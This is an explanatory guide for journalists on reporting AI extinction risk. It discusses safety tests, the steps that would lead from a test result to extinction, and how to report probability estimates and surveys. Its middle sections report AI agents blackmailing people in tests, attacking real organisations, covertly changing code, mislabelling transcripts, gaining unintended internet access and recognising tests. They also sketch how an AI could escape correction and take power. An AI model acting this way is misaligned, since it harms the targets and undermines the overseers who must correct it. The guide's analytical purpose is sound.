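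The usual defence of contrived tests is that they are meant to find failures before they happen in use. Carmakers crash cars into walls to see what breaks, even though most drivers will never hit one. If a model can be led to blackmail someone, its developer would like to know before it has access to anyone's email, and one clear example may be enough to start work on a fix. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a single example might be a fluke. If a tennis player wrongly calls one ball out, you need to see more points to know whether the player cheats. They accept that models are improving so quickly that some early, rough results are worth publishing.

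The defence justifies running such tests, and developers should continue to run them. But it doesn't justify reporting the results as a forecast of what AI will do to people, which would be like using a crash test to predict how many drivers will crash.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen both sides. Agents attacked real organisations in exercises that involved no fictional affair and no order to succeed at all costs, so elaborate stories can't explain all the misbehaviour that researchers have seen. Järviniemi and colleagues, also at AISI, now recommend treating misbehaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in one. But Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, which is the sort of failure that contrived tests exist to find. Its prospectus also mentioned that the models appeared to have no goals beyond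 their assigned tasks, which looks more like recklessness than scheming. Recklessness can still do a great deal of damage, but none of these tests measured the further steps that would be needed for it to lead to human extinction.

The complaint about human-like language applies to reassuring claims too. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, which made the incidents sound like honest mistakes. After a closer look, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". When its researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the setting was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A reporter can avoid the problem by writing that the model "wrote that the target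 was simulated", which anyone with the transcript can check.

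## The steps between a test result and human extinction

An argument from an alarming test result to human extinction needs five further inferences. AI has to become far more capable than it is today. The misbehaviour seen in tests has to reflect lasting harmful aims, or develop into them. A system with those aims then has to escape correction, gain more power than people can take back, and use it in a way that kills everyone.

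News stories often report a test result and the possibility of human extinction but omit the steps between them. Evidence for one step is seldom evidence for the next, so a reporter should ask a source about each step separately. These steps describe loss of control. An argument about misuse needs different steps because a person supplies the harmful aim.

### From today's models to far more capable ones

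This inference has the most evidence behind it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that earlier human work had not received proper credit.

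AI has also improved at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Anyone who predicted in 2025 that AI would stay bad at such work was wrong. But a computer can check a proof, and a client can judge a finished design within minutes. Running a ministry or winning a war gives no such quick verdict, so developers have less to train on. METR (2026) drew a similar line in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It found the model a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results people can verify, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. (Anthropic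 could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.)

Automated AI research matters because it would start the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. Bengio and colleagues think that between now and 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Reporters can ask companies what share of their research AI now completes without a person's help, and whether their models are improving faster as a result.

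These scores are not evidence about the later steps, however fast they rise. For example, the fact that a system proved a theorem doesn't show what it would do with a bank account.

### From misbehaviour in tests to lasting aims

The tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that models sometimes deceive people and cross boundaries without anyone telling them to. In a follow-up to the blackmail experiment, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four more kinds of failure in simulated high-stakes work: AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, coached whistleblowers, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling comes closest to pursuing a lasting aim, because the agents were trying to affect something beyond their task.

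In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a theoretical reason to expect such aims. He argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so an AI system that plans ahead and understands the world would tend to seek money, computers and freedom from interference, even if nobody had given it a desire for them.

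The best objection is that a harmful act doesn't show that a model has a harmful goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently pursuing a test score, and would presumably have had no further reason to target the company once they had it. Anthropic calls misalignment "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of situations and "context-dependent" if it needs narrow conditions, and considers pervasive misalignment easier to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

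*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides this part of the argument into smaller claims, including that some systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Consistency is the next thing to look for. If a model pursued the same unrequested goal in coding, email and research tasks, and continued after its developer had tried to train that behavior out of it, that would be much better evidence of a lasting aim than another spectacular incident.

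### From lasting aims to escape from correction

People usually repair or withdraw a product that malfunctions, and Carlsmith expects they would often do the same with AI. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people will contain them and then respond with recalls, laws and treaties. He points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have held back from human cloning. A small correction of this kind occurred in 2026. Anthropic notes that AISI's cybersecurity tests allowed open internet access as standard when Mythos 5 attacked real targets, and that they no longer do.

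But people were slow to notice these incidents. OpenAI reportedly missed its agents' break-in for a week. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, and that the company found out only when it searched its records after OpenAI's incident. Nobody has shown that those models were trying to hide. Carlsmith argues that a system that was trying to hide might behave well for years after its release, until open defiance was worth the risk.

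Correcting failures also takes time and money. If AI speeds up AI research, people will have less time to learn from one failure before a more capable system arrives. If the safer way to build a system makes it slower or less useful, companies that choose it will lose customers to competitors that don't.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considered its models unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to misbehave without the company's monitors noticing. It listed the possibility that this view was wrong among the limitations of its assessment.

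Outsiders can ask a company what share of deliberately planted misbehaviour its monitors catch, and how long after an agent's first unauthorised act somebody notices it. If that delay shrinks from days to minutes while models become more capable, the optimists will have a better case.

### From escape to decisive power

A system that nobody can switch off would still have to gain power, and Carlsmith describes several ways it might. It could get people to work for it through payment, persuasion or blackmail, interfere in politics, develop new technology, or coordinate many copies of itself. It might also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling services that people want.

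None of the 2026 incidents came close to causing human extinction. Nobody has reported that the agents at Hugging Face gained lasting control of anything. Carlsmith counts a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, as a very serious failure, but he still sees an enormous gap between causing that much damage and taking power from all of humanity. Even an AI that plans brilliantly would need laboratories, materials and workers to invent a weapon or build a factory, and these would slow it down.

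Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, adds that AI agents' reliability lags far behind their capability, and that this protects people from a sudden takeover for now. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step plan without error only 37% of the time, and a takeover would need far more steps, with people trying to stop it. But an agent can sometimes correct its mistakes, and thousands of copies can try different plans. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last. He worries more about a slower harm, in which people rebuild their work around AI to make it reliable.

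The most useful thing to watch is how much control people give AI. A reporter can find out which banks, armies and power companies let AI act without human approval, and whether they have ever practised running without it. An organisation that can't function for a day without its AI has already given up some of its ability to correct the system.

### From power to extinction

No experiment bears directly on this step. The argument is that a powerful AI system could kill people without hating them. It might regard them as a threat or as competitors for resources, or it might pursue its aims without preserving the food, water and air they need. People have driven many other species to extinction without wanting them dead.

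But a system could take power and leave people alive. Carlsmith allows that developers might remove an AI system's willingness to harm people directly, even if it still sought power in other ways. He also considers arrangements in which people and AI share power, though he doubts they would be stable.

It is hard to name anything observable in the next few years that would settle this, but a reporter can still ask what the AI would lose by letting even a small human population survive. Some sources will have an argument that humanity would lose power but none that everyone would die. In that case, the story should use the weaker claim.

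### What Carlsmith's numbers mean

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise in a similar argument, assuming all the earlier premises were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all the premises hold by 2070. The table compares his 2021 estimates with higher ones, invented for this report to show how much the result depends on the estimates.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Higher set | Product so far |
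|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a flawed but attractive one | 40% | 20.8% | 60% | 43.2% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 80% | 34.6% |
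| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 20.7% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 19.7% |

Each figure in the higher set is at most 20 percentage points above Carlsmith's, yet the resulting probability is nearly four times as large. Two sensible people could look at the same evidence and differ by 20 points on every step. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he called his estimate "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, so a reporter who quotes the 5% should say that he no longer holds it.

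The last premise is a judgement that humanity's permanent, unintended loss of power would ruin its prospects, which could be true with billions of people still alive. The result is therefore also not a probability of extinction, and the headline "Philosopher sees 5% chance AI kills everyone" would be wrong even if it included the right date.

The table also shows that if the mathematics and freelance results made the first premise certain, Carlsmith's total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the premise about incentives were certain too, the total would be 9.9%. Raising it much further would require changing the figures for control and power, which need different evidence.

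Some people think this method understates the danger. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any single claim a very high probability, so adding steps drives the total down. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while three give 51%. People may also estimate a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments have probably ignored several warnings, which makes the next failure more likely. A catastrophe might also come by a route that isn't in the table. For this reason, Carlsmith treated his figure as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

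Someone who jumps straight to the conclusion can just as easily make the opposite mistake and overlook something that also has to be true. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in six. Reporters can ask a source to estimate the danger both all at once and step by step. If the answers are far apart, the source should be able to explain which one they trust.

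### Extinction as the default, or AI as a normal technology

Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the idea that disaster requires a long run of bad luck. They helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the case from the institute, which claims that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

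They argue that AI will not stop at the human level. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. They think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be wrong, and that this would be lethal. On this view, survival is the outcome that requires many steps, because people would have to get several difficult things right. But they think governments could prevent the catastrophe with sufficiently aggressive policies.

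One reply is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike politics and business. Another is that developers have far more influence over what they build than this argument implies. Carlsmith noted that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape many aspects of AI training. He also thought developers might be able to remove many power-seeking tendencies without great difficulty.

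Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers control the rewards used in training, but not the goals the system develops. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded people for having children but didn't stop them from inventing contraception. They also argue that methods that work on weak systems may fail on one that can outsmart its developers, and that nobody would get a second attempt. The main dispute is whether control of weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and a reporter can ask both sides what evidence would change their minds.

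The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws, habits and the need for reliability to slow AI in the same way, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

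They also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it is given. They argue that a company would not normally let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable at less important ones, and that audits, limits on access and automatic cut-offs can prevent harm even if alignment is imperfect. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They also make two predictions that are easier to check than most in this debate, that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

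The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies are among the quickest adopters of AI, and the feedback loop in AI research would start with them. A more obvious but weaker reply is that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by February 2026, and found that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that asking a chatbot for a recipe gives it no control over anything.

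The 2026 incidents also weaken the assumption that agents have to earn trust before they get access. OpenAI and AISI ran agents with reduced safeguards and a chance to reach real systems before the agents had shown they would stay within bounds. But both were running tests, people stopped the activity, and AISI changed its practice, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument is weakest against a system that behaves reliably to gain trust, because ordinary trials might not expose the deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem that researchers can study and solve.

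### Acting on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful check on both camps, partly because its contributors disagree. Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser. In it, Bengio and colleagues saw no immediate risk of loss of control from the systems of early 2026, but were unsure about later ones. They also reported that safety testing before release had become harder. Models can recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities might go undetected.

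The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it would be inaccurate to report this as a call for a ban or for patience. Journalists can still use the dilemma to question politicians who have chosen a side. They can ask a politician who proposes a law now how the government would repeal or change it if the danger proved exaggerated, and ask one who wants to wait what evidence would be enough and whether there would still be time to act on it.

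### Why a company can call its models low-risk and fear the next ones

Anthropic publishes a formal risk report every few months. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating covers different systems from the ones that some Anthropic staff fear could cause extinction, so the two need not conflict.

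The August rating covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026, including one it called Model 2 and did not plan to release. Mowshowitz notes that the rating leaves out risks from future models, except where a present model might corrupt a later one. So it does not cover Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Anthropic listed as a limitation that abilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale".

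The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had explained why the future might be different. It considered whether AI might sabotage an organisation's work in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. The report judged this very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, such sabotage would be "highly plausible", depending also on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them. An employee who expects the company to move from the first situation to the second can accept the low rating and still be frightened.

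More than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies, including a few of Anthropic's co-founders, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. As with the 2023 statement, a signature does not show that the person expects extinction.

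The low rating deserves as much scrutiny as a warning. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data, reviewed the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was more critical of February's equivalent section, which rated the risk very low. It wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

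Outside reviewers differ in what they can see and what they are free to publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reporter who writes that outside experts checked a rating should also report the conditions of the review.

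Mowshowitz accepts that the risk from present models is "low" but objects to part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic considered eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely or that the company could limit the harm. He replies that dealing with known dangers offers little assurance about those a company hasn't thought of.

A journalist could accurately write, "Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the models it had in July as low." "Anthropic says its AI is safe" leaves out the date and the kind of harm, and "Anthropic admits AI extinction risk is rising" presents a rating of existing models as a forecast about future ones.

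## How to report probabilities and expert opinion

Many warnings about AI include a percentage that people in the field call p(doom), the probability someone gives to AI causing a catastrophe. They often don't define the catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an online panic broke out in September 2026 when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

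When a weather service gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can check its records to see whether it rained on about one in ten of the days with that forecast. Nobody can do that for superintelligence, because nobody has built it, and no tested model could supply the number instead. Someone who gives "a 10% chance of extinction" is therefore expressing a degree of belief. They find extinction about as believable as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

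Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Readers may mistake the figure for a measurement, so journalists should write that Hinton "puts the chance at" 10% to 20%, not that "there is" such a chance.

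A rough number is more useful than an adjective. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 40%. A reporter can ask for a range and the reasons behind it.

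### The asteroid that had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth

In early 2025 astronomers thought the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how the probability of impact changed. It rose to 2.3% and then, on February 18, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next day it fell to 1.5%. After another night of observations it was 0.28%, and NASA later lowered it to 0.004%.

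These numbers came from measurements. Astronomers worked out which orbits fit their telescope observations, and the probability depended on how many of those orbits led to Earth. The European Space Agency explained at the time that the rise was an expected result of learning more about the orbit (ESA, 2025). Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earths long, with Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earths, and if Earth is still on it, the chance is about 3%. Another night of observations shortens the line again, Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops almost to zero. The estimated chance of a hit can therefore rise for a while even when the asteroid is going to miss.

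Along with the percentage, the public also had the Torino scale, which rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by combining the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. 2024 YR4 reached level 3. Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again* explains that this meant at least a 1% chance of localised destruction. The headline stressed the rise, but the article also gave the 96.9% chance of a miss and said the odds of a collision would probably fall to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that the asteroid then dropped to level 0.

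ESA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 2.8% and NASA's at 3.1%, a small difference because both agencies did the same kind of calculation. Estimates of p(doom) run from below 0.01% to above 99.9%. AI researchers haven't agreed on which observations should change the estimate, or by how much. A researcher's p(doom) could rise because of a new experiment or a persuasive conversation, so the reporter has to ask why it changed.

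Decimal places can make a belief look like a calculation. In August 2026, the blogger Liam Robins published an estimate of 17.42%, a little over a year after publishing one of 3.38%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) explains the change. Robins deserves credit for showing the reasoning and admitting to a large revision. But when an estimate has grown fivefold in about a year, its last two digits are uninformative, and a reporter should print nothing more precise than "about 17%".

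### Personal estimates that don't compare

The table gives some well-known estimates as news reports and online lists usually quote them. The details for Christiano come instead from his own 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | Not given | Not given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom", undefined | Not given | Not given |
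| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Not given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | Not given | Not given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not given | Not given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade | Not given |
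| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not given | Not given |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", undefined | Not given | Not given |

Ranking these people from most to least worried would be a mistake, because their estimates cover different outcomes. Christiano's 46% is more than twice Hinton's figure, but in the same post Christiano put the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. Most of the 46% was for futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which he reached by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, is unusual in having both a date and a defined outcome.

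Amodei's 25% is easy to misquote. He gave it at a conference in September 2025 when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity". But Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include a worldwide dictatorship, and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably not trying to be exact. An accurate report would quote his phrase and add that he did not define it.

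Omitting the period a probability covers matters as much as omitting the outcome. If the danger is spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, while 10% over a century is about 0.1% a year. Hubinger specified a decade when he gave his figure in support of a colleague's resignation. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives no period for Nanda's figure. Writing that "two researchers put the risk at 10%" would hide what could be a tenfold disagreement about the annual risk.

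The word "could" causes a different problem. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) might mean only that there is a more than 10% chance AI will have the ability to kill everyone. Hubinger had written that AI "could kill all humans" and, separately, that he put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The headline combined the two statements and left out the ten-year timeframe.

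People also introduce errors when they copy lists of estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits its list partly to Wikipedia and to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. It gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9%, while Axios gives 99.99%, a tenfold difference in the chance of survival. It gives Musk's as 10% to 30%, while Axios gives about 20%. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is more careful, warning that conditions, periods and definitions vary, and marking the people who build or fund the AI systems. A reporter should use any such list to find the original interview, and quote from that.

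### The AI Impacts survey and the effect of wording

Surveys at least put the same question to many people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts ran it in autumn 2023, before most of the progress that now shapes the debate. The group invited more than 20,000 people who had published at one or more of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

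All respondents got a general question about how good or bad human-level AI would be in the long run. Different random groups then each got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question was about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if human-level AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
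| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The share of people who answered at least 10% was 38% for the general question and between 41% and 51% for the other three.

Each of these figures covers more than extinction. "Disempowerment" could leave everyone alive, so "AI researchers see 5% chance of extinction" is inaccurate. Newspapers have little room for the full phrase, but "extinction or permanent loss of power" fits in most headlines.

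The answers about control are also too high to be consistent with the others. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes misuse too, but its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

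In the same survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming automatable only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a change of wording apparently moved the forecast by 69 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

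### One set of answers, four headlines

Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability of extinction and answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%. A journalist could write four different, defensible headlines from these answers.

| Statistic | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median, the middle of the answers in order | 5% | "Typical AI researcher sees 5% chance of extinction" |
| Mean, the total of 142 divided by ten | 14.2% | "AI researchers put extinction risk at 14% on average" |
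| Share answering at least 10% | 40% | "Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction" |
| Share answering below 10% | 60% | "Most AI researchers put extinction risk below 10%" |

All four are accurate. The mean is nearly three times the median because one person answered 90%. If that person had said 30%, the mean would fall to 8.2% and nothing else in the table would change. The share answering at least 10% has a different weakness because people like round numbers. If the two who said 10% had said 9%, that share would halve to 20%, but the mean would barely change.

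The median is usually the best single figure for what a typical respondent thinks, but it hides disagreement. A sentence such as "half gave 5% or less, but four in ten gave at least 10%" is much more informative. Reporters should also not present a share of people as a probability. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but this does not mean that such an outcome has a 38% chance of happening.

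### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If other sceptics also declined, the results would look too alarming.

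Differences in who replies could change a survey's result substantially. Suppose 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, but worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. The true share among everyone invited would be only 18%. If the unworried were three times as likely to reply, it would be 67%. There is no evidence that the bias was that large in either direction, but it is possible with a 15% response rate. A large sample doesn't correct for this bias, because inviting more people doesn't change which ones tend to reply.

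A self-selected audience can give very different estimates from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave an average of 50.5% before hearing the speakers. The median among the AI Impacts researchers was 5%. The Harvard question differed slightly and came more than two years later, but people who chose to attend an event on extinction were probably more worried to begin with.

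Tech Brew (2025) reports that more than 4,200 researchers took part in a survey led by University College London in summer 2024, and that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9% thought the reverse. Asked in an open question what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes "Our survey suggests not", but adds that the 3% is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

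The 3% is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because somebody can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. Asking directly about extinction may suggest the idea to respondents, while asking for their biggest worry leaves out their other worries. A reporter who has only one of these surveys should tell readers which kind of question it used.

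The choice of experts matters too. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied the arguments about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many of the experts it surveyed had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, though only about a tenth of the 1,090 invited replied. Safety researchers know the arguments, but often entered the field because they already found them convincing. Grace and colleagues noticed that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers. This may be because studying the risk makes people more worried or because worried people are more likely to study it, and the survey can't show which.

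Researchers' opinions also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Lab staff may know more about what is coming, or may have absorbed their employers' expectations. The interviewees were hand-picked, so the 20 who named this risk don't show that 80% of AI researchers share their view.

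### What forecasters add

Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions whose answers became known within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading each other, but their estimates hardly moved closer.

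Both figures are now more than four years old, so a story should present them as past estimates. Journalists can still learn from the gap between them. The superforecasters had better records, but no one has a record of predicting unprecedented events eighty years ahead. The experts knew more about AI, though Grace and colleagues concede that subject experts often forecast badly.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a success rate means little on its own, since anyone can be right every time about whether the sun will rise. Forecasters can only be compared with others who answered the same questions. A reporter who reads that somebody has "a 90% success rate" should ask how other people did on those questions.

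Some forecasts of AI progress already look too cautious. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory solved half of one such problem after only three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. The Yang–Mills proof came about a year later. Solving half a problem doesn't settle either forecast, but it suggests that both groups expected slower progress than there has been.

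This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities. It doesn't show that low estimates of extinction risk are wrong, because someone could underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right that people will keep control of it.

### The newest surveys

Two widely reported surveys from 2026 did not measure extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

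Those dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and 2050 was the median date if it happened. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts gave roughly a 40% chance by 2050. "Experts expect human-level AI by 2050" therefore overstates their confidence. According to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report after readers noticed a mistake over this kind of question, which asks panellists to predict the panel's future judgement.

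*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. This is good evidence that Anthropic's staff expect faster progress than the public does. It is not evidence that 91% of them expect a disaster, since a Nobel-level discovery could be a cure for a disease.

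In a September survey of national security professionals, 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The other 60% must have given a lower probability or no answer, so the typical respondent was less alarmed than readers might assume from the 40% figure. Ten million deaths would also be far short of extinction, at a little over one in every thousand people worldwide.

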